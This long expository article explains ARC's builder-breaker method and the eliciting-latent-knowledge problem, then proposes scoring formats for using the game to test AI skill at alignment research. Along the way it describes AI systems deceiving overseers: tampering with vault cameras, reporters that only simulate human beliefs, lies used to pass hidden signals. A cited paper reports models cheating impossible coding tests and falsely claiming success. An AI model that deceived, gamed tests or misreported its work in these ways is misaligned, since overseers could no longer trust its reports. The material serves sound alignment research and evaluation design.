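# Builder-breaker games as tests of AI skill at alignment research

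## What is the builder-breaker game?

The builder-breaker game is a research method in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. One player, the builder, proposes a way to train a safe AI system. The other player, the breaker, looks for a scenario in which developers follow the proposal exactly and still end up with a bad system. The game is played through argument, without experiments, and a single researcher can play both roles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano heads, used the game in its December 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper is about how to get a model to report what it knows, including things its human overseers cannot see, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It presents the problem largely through nine rounds of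 the game, none of which the builder clearly wins.

The builder proposes a training strategy, which is a procedure for training an AI system to have some desired property, such as answering honestly. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it examples, computes a penalty for wrong outputs (the loss), and adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the penalty (gradient descent). Developers choose the examples and the penalty but not the internal procedure the network learns, and several quite different procedures may score equally well on the same examples.

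A capable model could learn to please its overseers instead of telling the truth. When people grade its answers, training favours the answers they grade highly. Those are the true answers as long as the graders can check everything, but once the model has information they lack, a false answer can also get the highest grade. Penalising the lies that graders catch does not obviously help, since the model can also lower its penalties by getting caught less often. Christiano makes this point about current systems in *Returning to ARC* (2026) and writes that evidence from the last few years has made such an outcome look more likely.

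### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately simple story. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators, the moving parts that can lock, block or trap, and is too complicated for its owner to operate, so the owner trains an AI system to do it. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video this second model rates highest.

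The owner cares about the diamond, but the ratings are based on the video. Some action sequence might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. A person would rate the predicted video highly, and nobody would notice the trick from the plan, because the search covers plans that no human can follow step by step.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat all the cameras together. A human inspector who visits the vault is effectively another sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They would also rather avoid a world in which owners keep adding sensors to protect their diamonds from their own security systems.

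Their alternative uses information the predictor already has. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has hacked it, it must somehow have taken the hacking into account. In this sense it "knows" that the footage is false, though nothing in the video it outputs shows this. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. The researchers therefore add a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. ELK, in this setting, is the problem of training the reporter to answer honestly.

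### The first round

The builder starts with the approach most people would try first, which is to train the reporter only on easy cases, because people would label the hard ones wrongly. A weak AI operates the vault, so human judges can follow everything it does, including some clumsy and obvious attempts to tamper with the camera. The builder trains the reporter on questions about these scenes and hopes it will keep answering honestly when scenes become too complicated for the judges. This might work because the predictor already represents what is going on, and putting that into words may well be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

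To attack this, the breaker has to make an assumption about how the predictor works inside. The breaker supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the video so far and the actions), computes the probability of each combination of values for all the others, and uses the result to predict the rest of the video. The breaker supposes that the human judge uses a different Bayes net, with variables such as "where the diamond is". The judge watches the whole video, looks at the actions, infers the values of those variables and uses them to answer questions.

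Training could now produce either of two reporters. The builder wants the direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Suppose the human variable for the diamond's location can take the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports which of the human's options its location falls under. The unwanted reporter, the human simulator, ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred. It applies the human judge's own reasoning to only the video and the actions, then reports what the judge would have believed.

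A little notation shows why training cannot tell them apart. Write *v* for the complete video, *a* for the actions and *z* for everything the predictor has inferred about the scene. The direct translator's answer is some function T(*z*), and the human simulator's answer is some function H(*v*, *a*). Every label in the training set came from a person who saw *v* and *a*, and in these easy scenes that person was right. So for each training example

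T(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*) = the label,

and both reporters have exactly the same loss. They part ways only on scenes that the training set cannot contain. When a thief has replaced the diamond and left no visible trace, *z* includes the theft, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. The video still shows a diamond, so the human simulator answers that it is there. An owner who relies on the human simulator is back where the story began, with a system that does best by fooling people.

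If anything, treating the two as tied favours the builder. The labels are human judgements, so if a judge makes a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels, partly because they think people could plausibly eliminate errors from the training set, and partly because the problem looks hard enough without label errors.

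The researchers say only that it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the human simulator or the honest model. Under the rules of the game, that uncertainty defeats the strategy unless the builder can give a reason why training would favour honesty.

### The five steps of a round

With that example in hand, the general procedure is short. Christiano and colleagues list five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train on questions that people can answer with confidence.)
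2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. (The predictor and the human judge reason with different Bayes nets.)
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that test case. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder may demand more detail and then point out contradictions in it, or argue that the strategy would lead to the desired reporter after all.

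If the builder wins the argument in step 5, play returns to step 2 and the breaker has to find a new counterexample, a scenario in which the strategy yields a clearly bad system. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder has to find a new strategy. In practice, ARC's researchers often let the builder go back to step 3 and revise the desired reporter first, and abandon the strategy only when that no longer helps. The game can end well with either a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which casts doubt on whether a solution exists.

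The fifth step gives the builder a real but limited defence. In the first round, a builder might object that no actual neural network consists of a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that real networks are far messier, but they reject the objection because such a predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and a strategy that should work for any predictor has to work for this one. They also see no evident reason why a reporter should be forced to lie just because the predictor reasons neatly.

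Other objections do succeed, and Christiano describes one in *My research methodology*, the 2021 post in which he first set out this way of working. He had imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom and predicts people by simulating their atoms. The story contradicted itself, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. This ruled out the counterexample, but he could replace it with an AI that takes shortcuts in some places and still thinks in terms lower-level or simply stranger than any human's, which brought back the original difficulty. Much of the work in the game consists of adding detail to a vague story in this way until it either fails or starts to look like something that could happen.

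The players also leave out many details. A builder usually begins with a rough idea that covers many possible strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. The builder fills in specifics only if the breaker struggles, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician's informal proof, which is acceptable as long as somebody could make it precise on request. They also require a clear failure, in which the model gives an obviously wrong answer to a straightforward question despite having the information to answer correctly.

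### Three more rounds, and a mismatch of concepts

After the first round, the builder can try to improve the data. The first dataset couldn't rule out the human simulator because all the labels came from people who saw the same video and actions as it did. So in the next strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene using knowledge the observers lack. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will now get the label wrong, while the direct translator will get it right.

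The breaker answers with a better human simulator. This reporter still uses only human concepts, but it reasons with them as thoroughly as it can. It checks all hundred weaknesses where a real observer would check three, so it catches number 9. In training, it misses a trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator also fails, so no training example distinguishes the two reporters. Later the system may find an attack that depends on something outside human knowledge, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent to any engineer, and the improved simulator would report that nothing was wrong.

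If the gap is in human knowledge, the builder can try to fill it. In the third strategy, AI assistants help people do science, meaning broadly that they help people learn new things about the world. The better-informed people then operate the vault and label what happened. Researchers have several proposals for training such assistants safely, such as debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. All of these proposals have problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work, to see whether any difficulty remains.

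The breaker's counterexample concerns computation. A solution to ELK has to be competitive, which means that it may use only a little more computation than training the same system with no regard for honesty. Gradient descent and science acquire knowledge differently, and nobody has shown that they can acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. Training a stronger successor might well take less computation than training a system that could explain to people why a given protein folds as it does. If so, the predictor will understand things that the assisted humans cannot learn within the computation budget, and a reporter that simulates those humans will look perfect in training but fail on any tampering that exploits the difference. The builder could refute the counterexample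 with a good argument that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, using a similar amount of computation. The researchers regard that as a legitimate move that nobody yet knows how to make.

The fourth strategy tries to remove this efficiency gap by having gradient descent do the learning on behalf of humans. A speculative scheme called imitative generalization searches for the change to humans' picture of the world that would let them, again with AI assistance, make the best predictions. People then adopt the changed picture and use it to label the data. If this works, humans have the best model of the world that can be found with the available resources.

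The breaker now gives the counterexample that provides the report's main theme. In the worst case, the best-predicting Bayes net has no variables for human concepts such as "diamond" and "robber", and uses others that people do not recognise. The builder had hoped it would keep those concepts and add, say, a correct theory of transistors. A person who adopted this net could forecast the video superbly but would have no idea how to answer a question about a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is their term for finding the correct correspondence between the two sets of concepts.

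They do not take it as proof that ELK is impossible, because people who have the finished model can study it, which is easier than discovering it. The report compares this to a civilisation that receives the source code of its own universe from aliens. Writing that code might have taken the civilisation tens of thousands of years, but locating itself in the running program might take only a few. The builder still lacks a procedure for recognising the right correspondence when it has one, so it again risks rewarding a human simulator.

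In all four rounds, the breaker relies on the same bad reporter, the human simulator. Each new strategy makes the labels better informed, and each new counterexample simulates a human who is as well informed as the labels. The builder's remaining five strategies therefore leave the data alone and penalise the bad reporter for its internal workings. One penalises complexity, on the theory that imitating a whole human mind takes a longer description than translating a few concepts. The breaker replies that the human's Bayes net has a fixed size while the predictor's can grow, so translation becomes more complex than imitation once the predictor is large enough. The researchers acknowledge that some of the later replies are weaker. They say their case against a penalty on computation time leaves much more hope than the earlier counterexamples did, and their case against a penalty on inconsistent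 answers is far from watertight.

### Why a single failure is enough

All these verdicts rest on the worst-case standard, the rule that one possible failure scenario, however unlikely, defeats a strategy. Christiano and colleagues use this rule because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, for instance if it relied, without anyone noticing, on the systems being unable to outwit people. Warning signs might come late, and if progress is fast there may be no time to invent another method. The researchers would like a method that keeps working however large the models become and whatever the models learn.

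They also think the harder target may be easier to work on. A researcher can often think of one story of failure much sooner than anyone could establish how an algorithm behaves in practice. Toy cases become fair tests, because a strategy that has to work everywhere has to work in the toy case. Players can rule out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to program one, and they can reason about very capable systems while the available ones are still too weak to show the problem. The evidence for these advantages is the researchers' experience of their own work. Nobody at ARC compared the game with another method on the same problem. In the report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at only about 50 per cent.

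The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in its short statement of the approach that the worst-case standard may rule out strategies that would have worked by exploiting the structure of realistic models. A participant in ARC's 2022 prize contest for ELK proposals raised a more fundamental objection in a review of ARC's post announcing the report. The participant found it strange to discard a proposal over a single counterexample, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each lowers the chance of misalignment. That seems right for anyone who must decide what to do with next year's models. But ranking requires probabilities, and two researchers who agree that a scenario could happen may differ enormously on how likely it is. The worst-case rule lets them settle a round without agreeing on that likelihood.

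### Where the method came from, and where ARC went next

Christiano's 2021 post describes essentially the same procedure with one player. He alternates between proposing a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails, where failure means a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. His three worked examples also anticipate the ELK report. Human ratings of predicted videos fail because a plan can include hacking the cameras; AI assistants who help with the rating fail because they cannot access all of the predictor's latent knowledge; imitative generalization fails because the best model may not contain human concepts. The report adds two named players and an order of moves, so that strangers can join in. Christiano and colleagues also cite a similar, older method from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 essay on the "methodology of foreseeable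 difficulties", but they claim less for their version than Yudkowsky did for his. They use it as a daily working routine and are more tolerant of weird counterexamples. In their view, it plays roughly the role that proof plays in mathematics or experiment in the sciences, but it is not the only way to reach safe AI.

By October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had stopped pursuing most of the report's strategies, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It was instead looking for mathematical explanations of why a model behaves as it does. A more recent account by one of its researchers, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives priority to estimating from a model's internals how often the model would do something catastrophic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates about a 10 per cent chance that this programme will reach its most ambitious goals before AI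 makes human researchers obsolete.

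## Why use the game to measure research skill, and what would be scored?

Christiano and his colleagues devised the game for their own research. It is interesting as a test because many people in the field hope to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI systems, and developers who do that need to know whether the systems are good at it. Some of the work is fairly easy to check, since code either runs or crashes and another team can repeat an experiment. It is much less clear how to grade the reasoning in the ELK report, which is about reporters attached to models that nobody has built.

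### How people check different kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a clearly defined quantity, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Anthropic already has AI agents doing this kind of alignment research, and scores a method by how much of the gap to a perfect safety result it closes.

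In what Carlsmith calls normal science, evaluators have no single number to watch, so they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks people have a good record of answering them because experiments keep correcting mistaken ideas, and mathematics and logic provide reliable ways to check a derivation. Fields with less of either tend to struggle, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the living brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

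Conceptual research is work that evaluators can't rely on experiment or proof to judge, so they have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He expects this part of alignment research to be the hardest to evaluate, and therefore the hardest to automate. A developer who can evaluate a task can train a model directly on the evaluations, or at least keep adjusting the model until its work improves. If the evaluations are poor, the model may end up catering to the evaluator's biases, or the developer may be unable to judge its output. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human work in their field is good, so it isn't obvious whose standard an AI doing this research should meet.

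Market pressure may solve only part of this problem. Companies want AI systems that can devise business strategies, design products and find new approaches to cancer, and they will have trouble evaluating that work too. Carlsmith expects strong economic incentives to solve such problems, and some of the solutions should carry over to alignment. His argument is about evaluation in general, and extending it to conceptual work is a further step, which seems reasonable for general skills like noticing a contradiction. But a business strategy eventually makes or loses money, so its evaluators learn whether they were right, whereas nobody gets a comparable correction for a claim about a hypothetical reporter.

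Carlsmith also sees limits to this reassurance. A team can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe. The market's solutions might also come too late, or depend on much more powerful models that are more likely to be working against their developers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately check capabilities against revenue or global chip production, but can check alignment only through human judgement, which may be faulty. The commenter therefore thinks capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however much work people put into automating alignment. In the discussion of *Automation collapse*, an Alignment Forum post about automated safety research, one participant notes that nobody yet has well-developed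 arguments for believing people can recognise correct automated safety work.

If judgement is the only way to check a conceptual claim, verifying it may take as much skill as producing it. A test that relied on judges would then be no easier to trust than the research itself.

### Why a counterexample is easier to check than a strategy

The game partly solves this problem. Under the worst-case standard, a training strategy works only if it yields an acceptable system in every possible scenario, and no judge can check them all. But to show that a strategy fails, someone has to produce only one scenario where it doesn't yield an acceptable system, and the judge can concentrate on that.

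Mathematics has the same asymmetry. Suppose someone conjectures that every odd number above 1 is prime. Checking odd numbers one at a time could never prove it, but 9 refutes it, and anyone can verify that 9 is 3 times 3. For a harder conjecture, finding a counterexample might take years, while checking it might take a few minutes.

Judging a round of the game relies partly on opinion. In the first round of the ELK report, the judge had to accept two claims. One was that the human simulator would fit the training labels as well as the direct translator does, which can be shown in one line of algebra. The other was that a predictor might reason with a tidy Bayes net, which is a matter of opinion that the rules settle only by being permissive. Still, whether a predictor could work a certain way and whether a reporter would fit the labels are much narrower questions than whether a strategy is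 good.

The asymmetry also means that the game measures criticism more reliably than invention. A judge who upholds a counterexample knows that the strategy fails, but rejecting one shows only that this particular attack doesn't work.

### Proxies for work that nobody can grade

The game would serve as a proxy task, which people can score and use to estimate a skill they cannot score directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses such proxies in alignment research. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they do not covertly pursue a hidden objective. It argues that the plan could still fail because alignment research includes many "hard-to-supervise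 fuzzy tasks".

A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define how they know. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Physicists gave up this idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on that kind of correction, because their mistake could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system.

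The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. To make that estimate, someone has to decide what an experiment on today's models implies about a more advanced model, then combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, ten papers that each suggest an agent is safe are much weaker evidence if they all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

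People make such mistakes as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some AI errors will differ from any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, they may come to use arguments that people cannot follow, and agents built from the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. The paper cites developers' own reports from spring 2026. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The researchers add that many such errors are still relatively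 easy to catch.

One remedy they consider is to train agents on a related task that people can grade, and hope the skill carries over. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the related task might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become very good at that and learn nothing useful if the existing tests don't measure honesty. More generally, nobody can measure how well a skill carries over to the true task without some way of evaluating that task. The same difficulty applies when the related task is used for testing instead of training. A score for winning rounds of a game about ELK is informative only to the extent that it correlates with doing good conceptual research.

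Bowkis and colleagues suggest two possible sources of fuzzy tasks with known answers. Some tasks are hard for a newcomer to judge but easy for an expert, who can supply the answers. Others have answers from research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Builder-breaker rounds could provide both kinds of task. Someone who has worked on ELK for a year will often see at once whether a counterexample succeeds, and proposals that researchers broke after the cutoff would come with answers the model has not read.

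However, the game does little to test the skill that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most, which is combining uncertain evidence. Each round covers a single scenario and doesn't require players to do this. A model could be a superb breaker and still treat ten papers that share an assumption as ten independent confirmations.

### The 2022 task prize

The idea of using ELK proposals to assess AI systems dates back to at least spring 2022, when Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, announced a *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*. It offered between $200 and $2,000 for each task accepted into a dataset. Ought wanted to help resolve a disagreement over whether AI could help substantially with alignment. Jan Leike and Christiano thought it could, while Yudkowsky thought that any system able to do the important work would be dangerous for that reason. Ought pointed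 out that if 70 per cent of the research were easy to automate and 30 per cent out of reach, the 30 per cent would be the bottleneck. So it preferred tasks from the hardest parts of the field, giving the example of "generating good and novel ideas for ELK proposals".

The announcement also contained what amounts to a short round of the game. A researcher asks an assistant for an ELK strategy that is not in ARC's report. The assistant suggests rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second model predict other facts about the world, such as the activity inside the predictor. The researcher then asks how this could fail. The assistant considers a question that no human in the conversation can answer, such as whether the dark side of the moon is currently hotter than its average. A dishonest reporter could use its yes or no to signal something else, such as whether a particular artificial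 neuron in the predictor has an output above zero. That might help the second model more than the truth would, and nobody would catch the lie. To keep the task fair, Ought limited the assistant to web pages from before 8 March 2022 and excluded the results of ARC's ELK prize.

Several contributors proposed other tasks for breakers. One wanted a critic that takes an objective and identifies what would actually maximise it, such as tiny molecular smiley faces for "maximise smiles". Another wanted a model to search past writing on alignment for hidden errors, and thought finding one real error would justify reading thousands of false alarms.

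Submissions closed on 31 May 2022. Ought said that it would review them, contact the winners and publish a summary, but no results appear in the announcement or the discussion beneath it. In a public question session that August, Ought described its work on Elicit and indicated that it was not working on ELK. The prize produced a useful set of task descriptions, but it could not have produced a scored test by itself, because Ought asked for only 2 to 20 examples of each task, enough to show what the task was.

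The format of Ought's examples, which each pair an input with one ideal output, would also need changing. That format works tolerably well for summaries, but a weak training strategy may fail in many ways, and a breaker may find a real failure that the answer key omits. A builder-breaker test therefore needs a judge (a person, a model or a program) to decide whether each counterexample succeeds.

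### What a round exercises and what it leaves out

The game requires skills that conceptual researchers use in their ordinary work. A good breaker notices what a proposal assumes. For example, the builder's second strategy in the ELK report works only if a simulated observer is as easy to fool as a real one. The breaker then has to invent a case in which the assumption is false, which in that round was a more thorough human simulator. The builder has to repair the strategy without losing what was good about it. Both players have to keep a story consistent as they add detail.

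Alignment researchers also do much that the game leaves out. Before anyone could play the first round, ARC's researchers had to decide that ELK was worth their time, whereas a player taking a test is given the problem. This is a substantial omission, because Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the tasks that people supervise badly. The game also leaves out experiments, which make up much of alignment research.

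It is less clear whether the game tests skill at clarifying concepts. Someone had to come up with the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator, but if the test's instructions already explain both, a player only has to apply it. A single question about one proposal leaves very little room for new concepts. The full game leaves some, since ARC's discussion of ontology mismatch grew out of the fourth round.

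### Four formats and their scores

A tester can use the whole game or take one part of it.

| Format | The model receives | The model returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | A problem statement and a proposal | A counterexample, or "no break found" | Precision and recall |
| Repair | A proposal and a counterexample that defeats it | A revised proposal | Survival rate against a fixed set of breakers |
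| Judge | A proposal and a claimed counterexample | "Upheld" or "rejected", with a reason | Agreement with expert verdicts |
| Full loop | A problem statement and an opponent | Moves in both roles | Rating from paired matches |

**Break.** Suppose the breaker may submit at most one counterexample for each proposal, and a judge upholds or rejects it. Then

precision = upheld breaks ÷ claimed breaks

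recall = upheld breaks ÷ breakable proposals.

Precision falls when the breaker reports flaws that don't exist, and recall falls when it misses real ones. Suppose a test contains 40 proposals, 30 of them breakable. The breaker claims 36 breaks and the judge upholds 24. Its precision is 24/36, or 67 per cent, and its recall is 24/30, or 80 per cent.

This breaker claimed to find flaws in most of the sound proposals, although its precision and recall look respectable and don't show this directly. The judge rejected 12 of its claims. At most 6 of those can concern breakable proposals, because the breaker had already broken the other 24 correctly. So at least 6 concern the 10 sound proposals.

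How much a false accusation matters depends on the purpose. The contributor who would read thousands of false alarms to find one real error cares mainly about recall, while a research team with only an afternoon also cares about precision. To measure recall, the tester must also know which proposals are breakable, which in practice means proposals that somebody has already broken. If a breaker persuades the judge that a supposedly sound proposal is flawed, the answer key may be wrong.

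**Repair** is scored by survival rate, the share of revised proposals for which no breaker produces an upheld counterexample. A fixed set of breakers attacks each revised proposal, and each breaker gets a fixed number of attempts. The breakers must be the same for every builder, or the rates are not comparable.

A builder's survival is more impressive when the breakers are more likely to find flaws. If each of five breakers has an even chance of finding a certain flaw, and their chances are independent, all five will miss it only once in 32 times. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it about half the time, as one copy would. Builders can also survive by giving up on the original goal, so a repair should count only if it still aims at that goal. For example, a reporter that answers only questions people can check for themselves is hard to break but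 no use to the owner of the SmartVault.

**Judge.** The simplest score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the experts'. That share can be high for uninteresting reasons. If experts uphold 80 per cent of the counterexamples in a test, a model that upholds everything agrees with them 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

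Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their usual proportion of verdicts but gave them at random. In another invented case with 100 counterexamples, the experts uphold 70, the model upholds 80, and they agree on 76. Chance agreement would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so κ is (0.76 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.37. Perfect agreement would give a κ of 1, and the model that upholds everything would get 0.

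**Full loop.** Here two models play each other, and the tester wants to rank many models from the results. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons, gives each player *i* a strength θᵢ and sets

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Players of equal strength each win half the time. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. One player's strength is fixed at zero because only differences matter. If A wins 15 of 20 matches against B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated difference in strength is ln 3, about 1.1. If B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, the formula gives A odds of 6 to 1 against C, a win probability of about 86 per cent, even if A and C have never played each other.

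A single game would be unfair because the worst-case standard gives the breaker a large advantage. In a fairer match, the two models would play the same problem twice, swapping roles, and the model whose strategies withstood more counterexamples would win. Alternatively, the tester can estimate each model's building and breaking strengths separately, but this works only if builders sometimes win. If every strategy fails, wins and losses can't distinguish better builders from worse ones, though counting the counterexamples needed to defeat each strategy would still help.

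The ratings are relative, so the top-rated player may still be weak. The formula also places all skill on one scale, so it will fit badly if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### The player who always answers "broken"

Asking only whether each proposal is broken would be a poor test of skill with the material that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published, even though verdicts are easier to mark than counterexamples. The builder does not clearly win any of the nine rounds in the ELK report, and when ARC later described further approaches that other people had suggested, it gave one or two counterexamples to each. A program that printed "broken" every time would therefore have perfect precision and recall on a test made up entirely of such proposals.

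Adding sound proposals helps less than one might expect. In the invented set of 40, the program that always answers "broken" would be right about all 30 breakable proposals and wrong about the other 10, for a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. Both figures are higher than those of the breaker that did real work, although that breaker had to back each claim with a valid counterexample. So the test should require counterexamples and also report the share of sound proposals that the player declines to attack. The program scores zero on this measure, and the breaker that did real work scores at most 40 per cent, because it declined to attack only 4 proposals in all.

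The obvious difficulty is finding sound proposals when nobody has solved ELK. A tester can get them by relaxing the problem until a strategy that normally fails would succeed. Take the builder's strategy from the first round, under which the direct translator's answer T(*z*) and the human simulator's answer H(*v*, *a*) agree in training but can differ later. Now suppose the problem statement adds two stipulations:

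- Training always produces either the direct translator or the human simulator.
- Both the predictor and a person who watches the video correctly understand every scene that the system will ever meet.

Then T(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*) on every scene that matters, so the owner gets true answers whichever reporter training produces, and the strategy works. A player who replies that training might produce a human simulator is right, but under these stipulations the human simulator does no harm. The builder's third strategy, in which AI assistants help people do science, can supply another control item. The tester keeps the first stipulation and grants that the assisted people can learn everything the predictor knows within the computation budget, which the breaker had denied.

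These control items are easier than recognising a real solution to ELK, because the stipulations remove most of the difficulty. They catch players who attack by habit without reading the problem. They do this best in pairs, where each strategy appears once under the original problem statement and once under the relaxed one, and the player gets credit only for getting both right. A player who always answers "broken" then scores nothing, and one who guesses at random scores a quarter of the marks on average.

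The tester also has to disguise the pairs. If only sound proposals came with extra stipulations, a player could learn to answer "no break found" whenever it saw a stipulation. Some breakable proposals should therefore carry stipulations that make no difference. For the first strategy, the tester could add "The training labels contain no errors", since Christiano and colleagues granted the builder perfect labels from the start and the strategy failed anyway.

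## When does a counterexample really defeat a training strategy?

Precision and recall both depend on someone deciding whether to uphold each counterexample. Two experienced people can disagree about whether the reporter in a scenario is giving a false answer, or agree that it is and disagree about what this refutes. The ELK researchers wrote down part of their standard for judging counterexamples, and readers can infer much of the rest from their arguments with contestants.

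### What counts as a clear failure

To show the clear failure that Christiano and colleagues require, the breaker has to argue for three conditions:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. The question usually has to be about something concrete that people easily understand, and the case has to be a central example and not a borderline one.
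3. The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI picks a plan that removes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. The predictor can forecast what people would say about diamonds and about things being "still in the room", so it understands the question. The diamond has left the building, so the answer is wrong on any reading. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show what looks like a diamond, it has very probably taken the fake into account, because without the fake the camera would show an empty pedestal.

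Knowledge is the hardest of the three to define. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition and don't expect one until somebody solves ELK, so they look for informal signs. The hidden fact should have effects that people roughly understand, and the best prediction should depend on it. Some feature of the model's internal computation should track the fact, and that feature should improve the model's predictions. A scenario with all these signs is strong evidence against a strategy, but the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know the fact, and a person then has to decide.

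Borderline cases show what each condition excludes. Suppose that over many years the AI replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms. The model understands the question and knows exactly what happened, but it isn't clear that "the diamond is still there" is false, so this counterexample doesn't defeat the training strategy.

The breaker can sometimes rescue such a case by asking a different question. Christiano and colleagues discuss a chair that somebody replaces piece by piece within a minute. Whether it is the same chair is an old philosophical puzzle, but it looks the same because somebody chose matching pieces. If the reporter says it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, that answer is plainly false. The question of why a thing looks as it does often has a clear answer even when the question of what it is does not. This doesn't always work,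 for example if the overseers believe that bad air called miasma causes flu. Their idea of miasma is too poor to make many answers about it definitely wrong, and the researchers would never accept a counterexample that relied on it.

The other two conditions can fail as well. A participant in the forum discussion of ARC's contest imagined two worlds with the same training data. In one, "Is there a diamond in the room?" is about the diamond, and in the other it is about whether the speaker believes there is one. ARC replied that a failure would be ambiguous if people couldn't clarify which question they meant, but that a capable predictor can normally work this out from how people would discuss cases where the two meanings differ.

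Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that cannot tell real smiling people from tampered sensors. In a sense this predictor doesn't know which it is predicting, so even an honest reporter could not give the answer. One could reasonably say that this isn't an ELK failure, but the people relying on the system might still get the tampered sensors. A judge who rejects the case as a counterexample to an ELK strategy therefore should not conclude that the system is safe.

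### How much of the strategy falls

Once a judge accepts that a scenario is a clear failure, they have to decide how much it defeats. Breakers first try to defeat a whole category of strategies, but a counterexample may refute only the version the builder proposed.

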